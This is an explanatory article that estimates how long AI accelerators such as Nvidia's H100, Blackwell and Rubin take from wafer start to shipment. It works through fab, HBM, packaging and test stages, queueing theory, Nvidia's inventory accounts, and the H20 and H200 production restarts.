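# How long it takes to make an AI accelerator, from wafer start to shipment

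## What happens between a blank wafer and a shipped accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train and run artificial-intelligence models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, such as the H100 and the newer B300, though Google, Amazon and AMD design their own. Each one is a package that holds one or more logic dies, which do the calculating, and several stacks of memory. A die is a chip cut from a finished silicon wafer. Production takes months, during which the parts go through hundreds of process steps in factories belonging to several companies, mostly in Asia. The parts spend much of that time waiting for the next machine.

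The time from wafer start to shipment matters because it limits how soon a decision to make more chips can produce them. Published figures differ quite a lot, partly because of real uncertainty and partly because people measure between different events or use "lead time" for delays with different causes.

### The steps and the firms

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names outside suppliers for wafers, memory, assembly and testing. For a GPU like the H100, the work goes in roughly this order:

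1. Logic wafer fabrication: TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, builds dozens of copies of the logic die on a blank wafer.
2. Wafer test and dicing: a test contractor such as KYEC, also Taiwanese, probes each die for faults, and a saw then separates the dies.
3. Memory production, which runs in parallel with the logic work: SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which memory dies sit stacked on top of one another.
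4. Packaging: TSMC mounts the logic die and the HBM stacks on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring, and the interposer on a substrate, a method it calls chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS.
5. Final test: KYEC and other contractors check that the finished package works to specification.
6. Module and board assembly: Foxconn, also known as Hon Hai, puts each package on a module, and Wistron joins eight modules into a baseboard.
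7. Shipment: Nvidia sends the boards to server makers such as Super Micro, which build the servers.

The two branches meet at packaging. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the H100 as a logic die of 814 square millimetres with six positions for memory around it. In the usual version, five positions hold HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each, and the sixth holds a blank piece of silicon for structural support. Each stack exchanges data over a bus 1,024 bits wide, 16 times the width of an ordinary memory module's. A circuit board cannot carry that many wires that close together, which is why the package needs the interposer.

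Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip production, notes in its *Methodology* that packaging cannot begin until the memory has arrived. The total time therefore depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. Suppose the logic dies take four months and the memory takes three. Packaging then starts after four months, and faster memory would not shorten the total. If the memory instead takes five months, packaging starts after five, and the finished logic dies sit unused for a month. Something similar seems to have happened in 2026 with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. LaPedus reports in *Foundryecosystem Report* that problems qualifying Rubin's new HBM4 memory slightly delayed the chip's ramp. That one-off delay to a new product is weak evidence of how long a Rubin chip takes once production has settled.

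Testing appears twice in the list because mistakes get more expensive later in production. A failed packaging attempt can ruin the logic die and all the memory attached to it, so it saves money to find bad dies while they are still on the wafer. "Final test" is also a simplification. In *Burn-In at an Inflection Point*, a keynote at a chip-testing conference, Israni (2026) counts two production tests for high-performance chips in 2000, the wafer probe and the final test. By 2026 the sequence also includes a system-level test, which imitates real use, and burn-in, which runs the chip hot and at raised voltage so that weak units fail before they reach a customer. KYEC (2026) offers all four at the plant it opened in Singapore in May. Each extra test adds to the time a package spends in production.

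Transport also adds time. TSMC now makes Blackwell wafers in Arizona, but according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA to send Arizona Blackwell chips back to Taiwan for final assembly*, those that need CoWoS packaging are shipped to Taiwan for it. The packaging company Amkor is building an American plant that could do the work and is due to be finished in 2027 or 2028.

### Where the clock stops

*Nvidia's Ramp* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2023), published by SemiAnalysis in August 2023, gives an example with dates that follows one batch of H100s from order to use. The example helps explain to investors why Super Micro, which builds servers around Nvidia's GPUs, forecast flat revenue for the next quarter when Nvidia was supposedly selling GPUs as fast as it could get them. The explanation was partly timing. In the example, Nvidia places its order in March and TSMC starts production immediately.

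| Date | Event | Months after the order, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Nvidia orders, TSMC starts the wafers | 0 |
| July 2023 | Nvidia ships baseboards and records revenue | 4 to 5 |
| October 2023 | Super Micro records revenue for the servers, at the latest | 7 |
| November 2023 | CoreWeave, a cloud company, can start renting the servers out | 8 |
| January 2024 | Super Micro's October revenue appears in its published results | 10 |

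Patel and colleagues call this example fictitious. They stretched it to show the accounting lags and say that each step generally goes faster, so it should not be used to measure any stage. The rows still show how much the duration depends on which event is counted as the end. The same wafers could correctly be said to take under five months, seven months or eight. An investor who waited for Super Micro's accounts would see the effect of a March order ten months later, by which time Nvidia would have shipped several more months' worth of boards.

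For questions about chip supply, it makes sense to measure from wafer start, when the blank wafer enters the production line, to the day Nvidia ships the finished product. This is the part of the timeline that depends on chip production. The time after shipment depends on server builders and on whether a data centre has power and floor space ready, and more chips would not fix delays there.

Many estimates begin later than wafer start. Epoch AI counts its manufacturing lag from the completion of the logic wafer because it infers wafer supply from TSMC's revenue, which TSMC earns on finished wafers. This is reasonable for Epoch's purpose, but the lag leaves out all the time the wafer spends in the fab (the chip factory), so treating it as the total production time gives an estimate that is far too low.

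What counts as shipment depends on the product. An H100 leaves on a baseboard with seven others. Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced had shipped on 17 November 2026, is a whole rack of GPUs, processors and networking, so it needs more assembly and testing after the chips are done. Finished chips can also sit in a warehouse before they ship. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held roughly 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers once export approval came. Including those chips in an average time from wafer start to shipment would raise the average a good deal, even if no factory had slowed down.

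### Three delays that go by the same name

Cycle time is how long one unit takes to pass through production, including waiting. Order lead time is the time from a customer's order to delivery, so it also includes any wait for a production slot. Capacity lead time is the time from a decision to add production lines until their first output.

The H100 shortage of mid-2023 shows why order lead time should be separated from production time and the time needed to add capacity. In July of that year, Patel and colleagues expected the H100 to remain sold out until the first quarter of 2024, so a customer who ordered that month faced a wait of about half a year or more. Order lead time rose because more orders were already waiting for HBM and CoWoS packaging, which were scarce. The time needed to make each chip did not change, nor did the time TSMC needed to install a new packaging line.

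TSMC did have spare capacity for logic wafers. Sales of PCs and smartphones were weak, and it was using less than 70% of its capacity on the relevant process, so Nvidia ordered wafers well before it could package them. TSMC started them at once and then held them, almost finished, in what the industry calls a die bank. Each week in the bank added a week to the wafers' cycle time, counted from wafer start, but it didn't delay customers' GPUs, because packaging slots determined the delivery date. If anything, the bank helped, because the logic dies were ready when a packaging slot came free.

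TSMC also needed time to expand its packaging capacity. It had opened a large new packaging plant in June 2023, but much of the building still lacked equipment. TSMC did have idle machines from another packaging method, used mainly for smartphone chips, and Patel and colleagues noted that some of them could do parts of the CoWoS process. Reusing them could shorten the time needed to add capacity, but each H100 package would still go through the same steps at the same pace. Customers would see shorter waits only after the extra lines began to deliver.

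The three are separate in the short run, but over a longer period they affect one another because new lines eventually shorten the queue. A chip that is "sold out for nine months" could take four months to make, after a five-month wait behind other customers' orders. People often mistake the full nine months for manufacturing time.

### Little's law, and why a slow line can still have a high output

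Long cycle times invite another mistake, which is to think that a chip that takes six months to make must be a chip that factories can make only slowly. Throughput, the number of units finished per week or month, is a separate quantity. Little's law connects it to cycle time:

units in process = throughput × cycle time

*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) applies this to a chip factory that starts 1,000 wafers a day and has an average of 45,000 wafers in process. Dividing 45,000 by 1,000 gives an average cycle time of 45 days, without tracking individual wafers. The law is a theorem, so it doesn't need to be tested in the factory. It holds regardless of how many machines the factory has or the order in which it processes wafers. It does require consistent units and a steady state, meaning that the average flow in and out stays the same over time. Units need some care with accelerators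 because the fab counts wafers, the packaging line counts packages, and one wafer yields dozens of dies.

Suppose a supply chain starts and finishes 100,000 accelerators a month, with a cycle time of six months. It has 600,000 accelerators in process at any moment, from half-built wafers to units nearly ready to ship. If the cycle time doubled to a year, the chain would hold 1.2 million unfinished units but still ship 100,000 a month. More money would be tied up in unfinished goods, and any change of plan would take twice as long to affect shipments. The stage with the least capacity limits monthly output. According to Epoch AI, that stage was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025.

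At constant throughput, a factory cannot cut its average work in process without also cutting its average cycle time, or the reverse, according to a tutorial from INFICON, which makes equipment and software for chip factories. Both can usually be cut, because wafers spend most of their time in a fab waiting, as EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers, explains. Less waiting would get each chip to the customer sooner, but would not by itself raise the number of chips per month.

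The delay does affect shipments when output has to change. Suppose the same supply chain raises its starts to 150,000 units a month in January, and every stage has the capacity to handle them. Shipments stay at 100,000 a month through June because the units shipped in those months were started the year before. They rise to 150,000 in July. From January through June, the stock of unfinished units grows by 50,000 a month, from 600,000 to 900,000, which is six months' worth at the new rate.

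Halfway through, at the end of March, Little's law gives wrong answers if applied carelessly. Dividing the 750,000 units then in process by the 100,000 leaving each month gives a cycle time of seven and a half months, while dividing by the 150,000 entering gives five. The true figure is six throughout. An outsider who estimates cycle time from a company's inventory has this problem whenever the company is growing. Nvidia, for example, reported revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026 that was 103% higher than a year earlier.

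## Estimating the time each production stage takes

### Logic wafers

A fab builds a chip in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive resist, and a lithography scanner projects a pattern onto it through a mask. Other machines then etch material away or add it where the pattern allows, strip off the resist and inspect the result, before the process repeats for the next layer. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021) puts the total at 400 to 1,400 steps, depending on the product.

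The wafer returns to the same kinds of machine dozens of times because the machines cost too much for each layer to have its own. An extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, which prints the finest patterns, can cost $150 million. Wafers travel in lots of 25, queue for most machines, and wait again during processing. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, Robert Leachman, an engineering professor at Berkeley, explains that a scanner may need only a minute per wafer, but no wafer can leave until the whole lot has finished, which can take 45 minutes.

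The usual rule of thumb is to multiply the number of mask layers by the days a fab needs per layer, counting everything from one lithography step to the next. Leachman's 2017 figures are 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average and 0.8 in the best fabs. Other figures that EmbeddedRelated collected are mostly higher: 1.5 days from GlobalFoundries' technology chief in 2017, 1.5 to 2 from a Qualcomm engineer in 2019, and 2.5 from a 2010 survey of fabs.

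Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips use versions of TSMC's 5 nm process. Outside estimates of its mask count are fairly close together: 70 from the industry site SemiWiki, 75 to 80 in AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, and around 81 from WikiChip, an online encyclopaedia of chip technology. Multiplying gives these fab times:

| Mask layers | Days per layer | Time in the fab |
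|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 70 days, or 10 weeks |
| 80 (illustrative) | 1.2 (illustrative) | 96 days, or 14 weeks |
| 81 | 1.5 | 122 days, or 17 weeks |
| 81 | 2 | 162 days, or 23 weeks |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the days per layer, which depend on how the fab runs.

An older estimate of 100 days for 5 nm still circulates. *Understanding Lead Times*, published by ECIA, an association of component makers and distributors, repeats it almost word for word from Semiconductor Engineering, so the two count as one source. The estimate assumed 100 layers and no EUV, but TSMC used EUV heavily at 5 nm. WikiChip estimates that 11 to 13 EUV masks replaced about 35 of the older kind. Using fewer masks tends to shorten production. According to TSMC's 2019 annual report, its 6 nm process needs fewer mask layers than its 7 nm process and has shorter production cycles. The 100-day figure is still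 plausible for 5 nm, but its original assumptions don't support it.

The best evidence for 3 nm, which some newer accelerators use, is how long TSMC took to make its first batch. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors to expect mass production in the second half of 2022 but revenue only in the first quarter of 2023, because "it takes cycle time to have all those wafer out", as quoted in AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*. TSMC records revenue when wafers leave the fab, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments*. Production reportedly began in early September, and TSMC had made and tested the first batch by its ceremony at the end of December, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production*, so the batch took at most 17 weeks. Priority may have shortened that time, but the process was also new, and cycle times usually fall as a process matures. An illustrative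 100 layers at 1.2 days each would also take 17 weeks. TSMC's revised 3 nm process, N3E, has six fewer EUV layers, which should make it somewhat quicker, according to analysts cited in AnandTech's *TSMC's 3nm Journey*.

BCG and SIA give about 12 weeks for an average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. This is the main evidence for an upper figure of 20 weeks, and it is not very strong. The same range appears in a February 2021 article that the trade site EMSNow reposted, but SIA wrote that article too, so it isn't independent evidence. Four pages after giving the range, BCG and SIA also describe fabrication as taking "one to two months". However, the layer estimate uses a different method and gives numbers similar to the 14 to 20 weeks. A chart from NXP, which makes car and industrial chips, shows 14 weeks in the fab out of 21 in total, so 14 weeks is not extreme even for a company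 that works mostly outside the leading edge. ECIA's own range, from an average of 12 weeks to more than six months, also includes assembly, testing and transport.

For accelerators, 12 to 20 weeks still seems a reasonable range, with the lower end for a mature process in a fab that isn't too full, though a more recent figure suggests that 20 weeks could be too low. *From Latency to Reaction* (2025), by the chip equipment industry association SEMI, reports that fab cycle times have grown by 14.8% a year since 2020, which would turn an average of 12 weeks into 24 over five years. But an industry-wide average also rises when fabs switch to more complicated chips, even if every existing process runs at its old speed. TSMC's 5 nm process did not double its number of layers in those years.

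### Why full fabs are slow

How full the fab is matters because queues grow much faster than the workload. The mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for this in 1961. For a single machine, it is roughly:

average wait = u/(1 − u) × variability × average processing time

Here u is utilisation, the share of time the machine is busy. Variability measures how irregularly lots arrive and how much their processing times differ. It is the average of two squared ratios: the standard deviation of the times between arrivals divided by their mean, and the same ratio for processing times. If lots arrived at regular intervals and all took the same time to process, variability would be zero and no lot would wait. In a fab, variability is higher because machines break down, and because furnaces release several lots at once that then arrive together at the next machine.

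Suppose processing takes an hour and variability equals 1. The average lot then waits one hour at 50% utilisation, 5.7 hours at 85%, and 19 hours at 95%. Going from 85% to 95% increases output by only 12% but multiplies the wait by about 3.4. Total cycle time grows less than this, because it includes the processing itself and because not every machine in a fab is equally busy. Waits are also shorter than the formula gives when several interchangeable machines share one queue. This is probably one reason why TSMC describes cycle time as "short" in fabs that process more than 100,000 wafers a month and "long" in those that process about 10,000.

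Splitting work unevenly between machines can lengthen waits as much as adding more work. INFICON's *Fab Trade-Offs* describes operators who prefer one of several equivalent machines, perhaps because it is newer or easier to reach. If two machines could each run at 85% utilization but operators load one to 95% and the other to 75%, the average wait across all lots roughly doubles by Kingman's approximation, even though the fab processes the same number of wafers.

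In mid-2023, when TSMC's 5 nm lines were less than 70% full, the factor u/(1 − u) was at most 2.3. H100 wafers should have moved through the fab quickly then, before they went into storage to wait for packaging. The same chip would take longer to make in a full fab, so an estimate based on one period may be wrong for another.

Fabs can also move selected wafers to the front of each queue. These priority batches, called hot lots, often contain engineering wafers that a company needs to approve a new product or solve a production problem. A hot lot's cycle time can come close to the pure processing time, but other lots wait longer. Posters in a SemiWiki forum thread disagree about how much longer. One says that other products stop to let the hot lot pass, which lowers output, and that a line has very few such slots each month. Another expects much less disruption unless a machine needs a new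 setup for the hot lot.

Both could be right, depending on how full the line is. Suppose each machine is kept idle 2% of the time so that it is free when a hot lot arrives. A machine that is busy 93% of the time must then fit 93 hours of work into 98 hours instead of 100, and ordinary lots wait about 40% longer. On a machine that is busy 70% of the time, they wait only 7% longer. In either case, the time it takes to get the first samples of a new chip is a poor guide to how long volume production takes, since most wafers cannot have priority.

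### High-bandwidth memory

HBM production starts out much like that of ordinary DRAM, the working memory in computers, but takes longer because the maker also has to stack the dies. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) describe the extra steps in *Scaling the Memory Wall*. The maker etches narrow holes in the wafer and fills them with metal to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), which carry power and data up through the stack. The top die doesn't need vias because nothing sits above it. The maker then fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds its back until the vias show, and forms tiny metal bumps on both sides. Finally, it stacks 8 or 12 memory dies on a base die that controls them.

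Samsung and Micron bond the layers one at a time with heat and pressure. SK Hynix forms the joints in a batch with a single heating step, which gets more stacks through the line. The maker must also test the stack, because a single bad layer can spoil it. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of 8-layer stacks and 89% of 12-layer stacks survive. Patel and colleagues give a slightly lower figure of 87% for 12 layers. They expect real losses to be worse, since small misalignments that are harmless in a short stack add up in a tall one. Lower yields mean that the maker must start more wafers to get the same number of good stacks, but they don't change how long each good stack takes.

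The main public figures for HBM's total production time are from March 2024. *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* (2024), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, gives more than two quarters "from wafer start to final packaging". It also puts HBM's production cycle at 1.5 to 2 months longer than that of DDR5, the ordinary server memory of the time. Two quarters is 26 weeks, so the memory could take longer to make than the logic wafer, even though the logic wafer is the more advanced product.

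These figures predate most HBM3E production and don't cover Rubin's HBM4. TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025) forecasts higher costs for HBM4 but gives no production time. HBM4 has larger dies and 2,048 data connections, up from 1,024. SK Hynix and Samsung have also worked with foundries to make the base die on a logic process. This need not add to the total time, because a foundry can make base dies while the memory maker processes its own wafers, but it does add another part that could arrive late. HBM4 probably takes at least as long as the 2024 figure, especially in its first year, though any estimate of how much longer would be a guess.

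### Packaging and final test

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* allows one to four weeks for wafer test and dicing, then about eight weeks from the start of CoWoS packaging until the accelerator counts as finished goods.

TSMC does the first part of CoWoS on a whole wafer of interposers and later attaches the interposers to their substrates. During the process, it deposits and plates metal, grinds surfaces and moulds protective material around the chips. Patel and colleagues explained in 2023 that the silicon interposer is only 100 micrometres thick, about as thick as a sheet of paper, and that larger ones are more likely to crack or peel. Blackwell uses a newer version, CoWoS-L, which replaces the single piece of silicon with layers of wiring and embeds small silicon bridges where the chips need the densest connections.

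Epoch's model assumes eight weeks, with a range of six to ten. The assumption apparently draws on ECIA's article, which gives four to eight weeks for the assembly and test of chips in general. SIA's February 2021 article gives about six. Many of those chips are far simpler than an accelerator. Pericom, a maker of small chips for timing and connecting other components, could turn stored wafers into finished products in three weeks or less. An accelerator should be near the long end of the general range or beyond it, so eight weeks is plausible.

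The eight weeks covers assembly and testing together, so we can't tell from it how much longer a Blackwell or Rubin package spends in test than an H100 did. The extra time on the test machines is probably small compared with eight weeks, but the extra time spent waiting for a machine could matter more. If the machines are busy 80% of the time and each test becomes 15% longer, they will be busy 92% of the time unless the test company buys more of them. By Kingman's approximation, the average wait would then more than triple.

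Because some packages fail, Nvidia has to start more than it ships. Epoch estimates that CoWoS-S, the older version used for the H100, has a yield of 95 to 99%. At 95%, Nvidia would need to start about 1,053 H100 packages to get 1,000 good ones. The 53 failures would waste 53 working logic dies and 265 stacks of HBM, each of which took months to make. CoWoS-L had lower yields at first, but a change to one of Blackwell's masks fixed the problem by late 2024. Nvidia can package replacements immediately if it has ordered spare parts, but otherwise it has to wait for new ones to be made from blank wafers.

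### Working out the critical path

Packaging needs both the logic dies and the memory, so the total is:

total time = the longer of (logic fabrication + wafer test) and (HBM production) + packaging and final test

The logic path takes 22 to 30 weeks, or about five to seven months: 12 to 20 weeks for fabrication, 2 for wafer test and dicing, and 8 for packaging and final test. This is longer than the four to five months in SemiAnalysis' hypothetical H100 example. Using the extremes of Epoch's ranges for the later stages would widen the range to 19 to 34 weeks, though the stages are unlikely to all be at their fastest or slowest together.

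If the HBM has to start from blank wafers on the same day as the logic, it takes longer, at 34 weeks (26 plus 8). The 26 weeks are based on TrendForce's figure of "over" two quarters, so the total may be slightly too low. It also assumes that by "final packaging" TrendForce meant packaging the memory stack, which seems the more likely reading because TrendForce was comparing HBM with DDR5, which never goes through CoWoS. If TrendForce meant packaging the finished accelerator, the 26 weeks already include CoWoS, and the memory path falls within the range for logic.

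In planned production, memory makers can start their wafers 12 weeks before TSMC starts the logic. The logic takes 12 weeks to make and 2 weeks to test, so both parts are ready 14 weeks after the logic wafer starts, and the accelerator takes 22 weeks from that same start. TrendForce gave the long production cycle as a reason for buyers to order HBM early, and reported that customers had placed most of their 2024 orders by March of that year. The better estimate is therefore 22 to 30 weeks when a company has planned its memory supply, and 34 weeks when it suddenly needs more of every part.

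Stocks of parts shorten the path, but only if they include the part that would otherwise arrive last:

| Parts in stock when production begins | Logic dies ready | HBM ready | Finished accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | week 14 to 22 | week 26 | week 34 |
| HBM only | week 14 to 22 | at once | week 22 to 30 |
| Logic dies only | at once | week 26 | week 34 |
| HBM and nearly finished logic wafers | about week 2 | at once | about week 10 |
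| HBM and tested logic dies | at once | at once | week 8 |

The fourth row resembles the die bank of 2023 once packaging slots became available. TSMC still had to do a few processing steps on those wafers, so ten weeks is a little too short.

Nvidia probably keeps some HBM. It reported $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch assumes that HBM makes up about half of the portion meant for data-centre GPUs. A stock like this can support a temporary increase in packaging. For example, a company might have plenty of logic dies and enough spare HBM for eight weeks of packaging at its current rate. If it raises packaging by half and orders the extra memory on the same day, the spare HBM covers the increase for 16 weeks. The new memory takes 26 weeks to arrive, so packaging has to return to its old rate for the ten weeks in between.

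## Checking the estimate against models, accounts and production restarts

Adding up the stages gave 22 to 30 weeks for planned production, and 34 weeks if the memory also has to start from blank wafers. Without published dates for a real batch of accelerators, any check on these numbers has to be indirect.

### Epoch AI's manufacturing lags

Epoch AI uses chip sales to estimate how much of the world's packaging capacity, HBM and advanced logic wafers the largest AI chip designers use each quarter. A chip that Nvidia sells in May probably entered packaging in March, so counting it against April-to-June capacity would put the demand in the wrong quarter. Epoch therefore assumes that each chip uses logic wafers 10 weeks before it is sold, and packaging and HBM 8 weeks before. If sales are spread evenly over a 13-week quarter, 10/13 of the logic wafers, or 77%, are used in the quarter before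 the sale. The share for packaging is 8/13, which Epoch rounds up to two-thirds.

The estimate of 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, runs from wafer completion to shipment. In a separate data insight, Epoch AI puts logic fabrication about 16 weeks before shipment but doesn't specify the exact event it counts from. The middle of fabrication would fit, because a wafer that spends 12 to 14 weeks in the fab and ships 10 weeks after completion reaches its halfway point 16 to 17 weeks before shipment. The event can't be wafer start, because that would leave only six weeks for fabrication.

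This might be the whole explanation, but it doesn't fit how the data insight uses the number. Epoch AI also infers wafer supply from TSMC's revenue there, so the lag should start from finished wafers. The 16 weeks could be an older or different guess. In the FAQ for the components data, Epoch gives a third figure, 12 weeks for logic. As of June 2026, the changelog in Epoch's *AI Chip Components Documentation* listed only the initial release, so it doesn't show why the figures differ.

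The choice of lag makes little difference to annual results. With the quarterly wafer supply in Epoch's methodology, a 16-week lag gives about 3.4 million advanced wafers for 2025 chips, and a 10-week lag gives about 3.6 million. The shorter lag would lower the data insight's estimate of the share of those wafers used by AI designers from 12% to a little over 11%.

Quarterly results are more sensitive. Epoch estimates that the four designers it tracks used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025, and calls that quarter fragile. For example, if chip sales were 30% higher in the second quarter than in the first, Epoch's usual split would put first-quarter packaging demand at 99% of capacity. A six-week lag would lower this to 94%, and a ten-week lag would raise it to over 101%, which is impossible. Both lags are within Epoch's range for packaging. The estimate for that quarter also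 depends on a guess about when Nvidia finished several hundred thousand chips that it could not sell because of export controls.

Epoch's lags are a weak check on the stage estimate because both draw on the same general industry sources, BCG and SIA's report and ECIA's article. Neither source includes measurements of accelerator batches. Epoch notes that the lags would be wrong if TSMC gave AI chips priority. Its totals agree well with outside estimates. For example, Epoch estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. But changing the lag by several weeks would barely change an annual total, so this agreement is weak evidence about timing.

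### What Nvidia's inventory implies

Nvidia's accounts are more useful because they cover real stock, though only in dollars. Little's law works for dollars as well as for wafers. Nvidia records inventory at cost, so the matching flow is its cost of revenue, the cost of the goods it sold. Using revenue, which is about four times larger, would give about a quarter of the correct time.

NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* reports inventory of $21.4 billion on 25 January 2026 and a cost of revenue of $17.0 billion for the 13 weeks before. The calculation is:

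$21.4 billion ÷ $17.0 billion × 91 days = 114 days

The same calculation works for each part of the inventory:

| Part of inventory, January 2026 | Value | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | 20 |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | 47 |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | 47 |
| Total | $21.4 billion | 114 |

Epoch assumes that a logic die enters Nvidia's work in process only when TSMC hands it over, so the 114 days leave out the 12 to 20 weeks in the fab. Nvidia's promises to pay for wafers still in the fab are supply commitments, which are not part of inventory. The work in process should therefore match only the later stages, for which the stage estimate allows 10 weeks: two for wafer test and dicing and eight for packaging and final test.

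The figure from Nvidia's accounts, 47 days or 6.7 weeks, looks too short. Most of the difference probably arises because Nvidia values unfinished units only at the costs it has incurred so far. Epoch's figures for 2025 allow a rough correction. Across the four designers, logic made up about 13% of the cost of components, HBM 60%, packaging 16% and other parts 10%. A die waiting for wafer test is therefore valued at about 13% of the cost of a finished unit. A unit in packaging is valued at about 82%, which includes its memory and, on average, half of the packaging cost. Two weeks at 13% and eight weeks at 82% are equivalent to 6.8 weeks at full cost, almost the same as the 6.7 weeks in the accounts.

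The match is this close partly by luck. Nvidia was growing quickly, and most of the units in its inventory in January would have left during the following quarter, when its cost of revenue was $20.5 billion (NVIDIA, 2026). Dividing by that figure instead gives 39 days, or 5.6 weeks. With the same correction for partial cost, the estimate for test and packaging falls from ten weeks to about eight and a half.

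The balance also covers the whole company, including gaming GPUs, networking equipment and rack parts. Epoch attributes 70 to 80% of it to data-centre GPUs. Rack parts could pass through faster than GPUs, or wait longer because another part is missing, so it isn't clear whether they make the estimate too high or too low. Based on the accounts, the later stages probably take more than four weeks and less than twenty, but the accounts aren't precise enough to distinguish eight weeks from ten.

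Nvidia's finished goods include the roughly 700,000 H200s it reportedly held for China, which Epoch values at $3,480 each, or about $2.45 billion in total. Without them, finished goods fall from 47 days to 34, or to 28 using the next quarter's cost. So Nvidia's finished products seem to wait four or five weeks before it records the sale.

The stage estimate doesn't include this wait, since it ends when the accelerator becomes finished goods. Epoch's model effectively leaves it out too, because it uses the same eight weeks for the time from packaging to finished goods and the time from packaging to sale. If accelerators typically wait as long as Nvidia's other products, planned production would take about 26 to 35 weeks from wafer start to shipment. But gaming cards may account for some of the wait, and Nvidia could presumably ship an urgent order sooner, so it seems better to treat the wait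 as a possible addition than as part of the time needed to make a chip.

Other quarters give similar totals:

| End of quarter | Inventory | Days at that quarter's cost | Days at the next quarter's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $19.8 billion | 119 | 106 |
| January 2026 | $21.4 billion | 114 | 95 |
| July 2026 | $31.6 billion | 119 | 98 |

The last figure uses a cost of $29.2 billion for the quarter to October 2026, calculated from the revenue of $115.8 billion and gross margin of 74.8% that NVIDIA reported. Its July results don't list work in process separately, so the correction for partial cost isn't possible there.

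The increase from 114 to 119 days between January and July does not show that production slowed. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said that inventory had grown because the company was preparing to launch Vera Rubin. Nvidia began production shipments in August, so in July its Rubin parts were already in inventory but had added almost nothing to the cost of goods sold. Kress also described extreme memory prices. When prices rise, newly bought HBM raises the value of inventory before it raises the cost of goods sold, so the calculated number of days increases even if every chip moves at the same speed.

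### The H20 restart of 2025

If a company stops making a chip, sells all its stock and then restarts from blank wafers, the time from the new order to the first delivery would be close to the full production time, plus any wait for a production slot.

The H20 nearly provided such a case. It was a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules for China. In April 2025 the US government blocked its sale there without a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. The government reversed its position in July. By then TSMC had reassigned the production lines to other chips, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said making new H20s from scratch could take nine months. Later that month Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more from TSMC.

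Nine months is about 39 weeks, five more than the estimate for a chip whose memory must also start from blank wafers. Those five weeks could be the time needed to get production slots back. If Nvidia already had the memory, the chips would take 22 to 30 weeks, leaving 9 to 17 weeks to wait for slots. Huang's figure fits either account. He may also have meant the time needed to return to full volume, which would come later than the first finished chip. The remark is good evidence that, at least in Huang's view, a restart takes longer than four or five months, but it doesn't show how long any stage takes.

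Nvidia also still had a lot of H20s in stock. Epoch estimates 600,000 to 700,000 from Nvidia's $1.9 billion inventory write-down, in line with independent reports. Nvidia sold about 350,000 a quarter before the ban, and at that rate the stock would have lasted five or six months. Chips ordered in late July and delivered nine months later would have arrived in April 2026, about three months after the stock would have run out. This could explain why Nvidia would place a new order while it still had so many chips.

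H20 sales never returned to their old rate. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, they were about $50 million for the quarter, and large orders didn't arrive because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China. Nvidia had far more chips than it needed for those sales, so even if TSMC started the new wafers, the sales figures can't show when it finished them.

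### The H200 restart of 2026

In March 2026 Huang announced that Nvidia was restarting production of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, for customers in China. According to Kress, H200 shipments to China-based customers made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter from late April to late July. That revenue was $89 billion, so the shipments were worth less than $890 million. At an illustrative price of $25,000 each, that is fewer than 36,000 chips, or about 5% of the number Nvidia reportedly had in stock at the end of 2025.

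These shipments almost certainly did not come from the new production. Even if TSMC had started wafers on 1 March and the memory had been ready, 22 weeks of production would have ended on 2 August, after the quarter closed. Nvidia could have delivered sooner by packaging stored dies, but it had little reason to when it had hundreds of thousands of finished H200s. The two to five months between the announcement and these shipments therefore reflect the time taken to arrange sales and should not be used to estimate production time.

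The deliveries reported in August are even easier to mistake for confirmation of the estimate. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips in recent weeks. That is roughly five months after the March announcement, which is close to the bottom of the estimated range. But those 20,000 chips would be only 3% of the old stock, so they could have come from it.

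Import restrictions seem to have limited H200 deliveries to China much more than production did. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that more Chinese buyers had American licences but that deliveries were still negligible. China was also approving imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In November, EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* reported an estimate that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. The source is weak, but if the number is even close, Nvidia could have supplied these buyers many times over without starting any new wafers.

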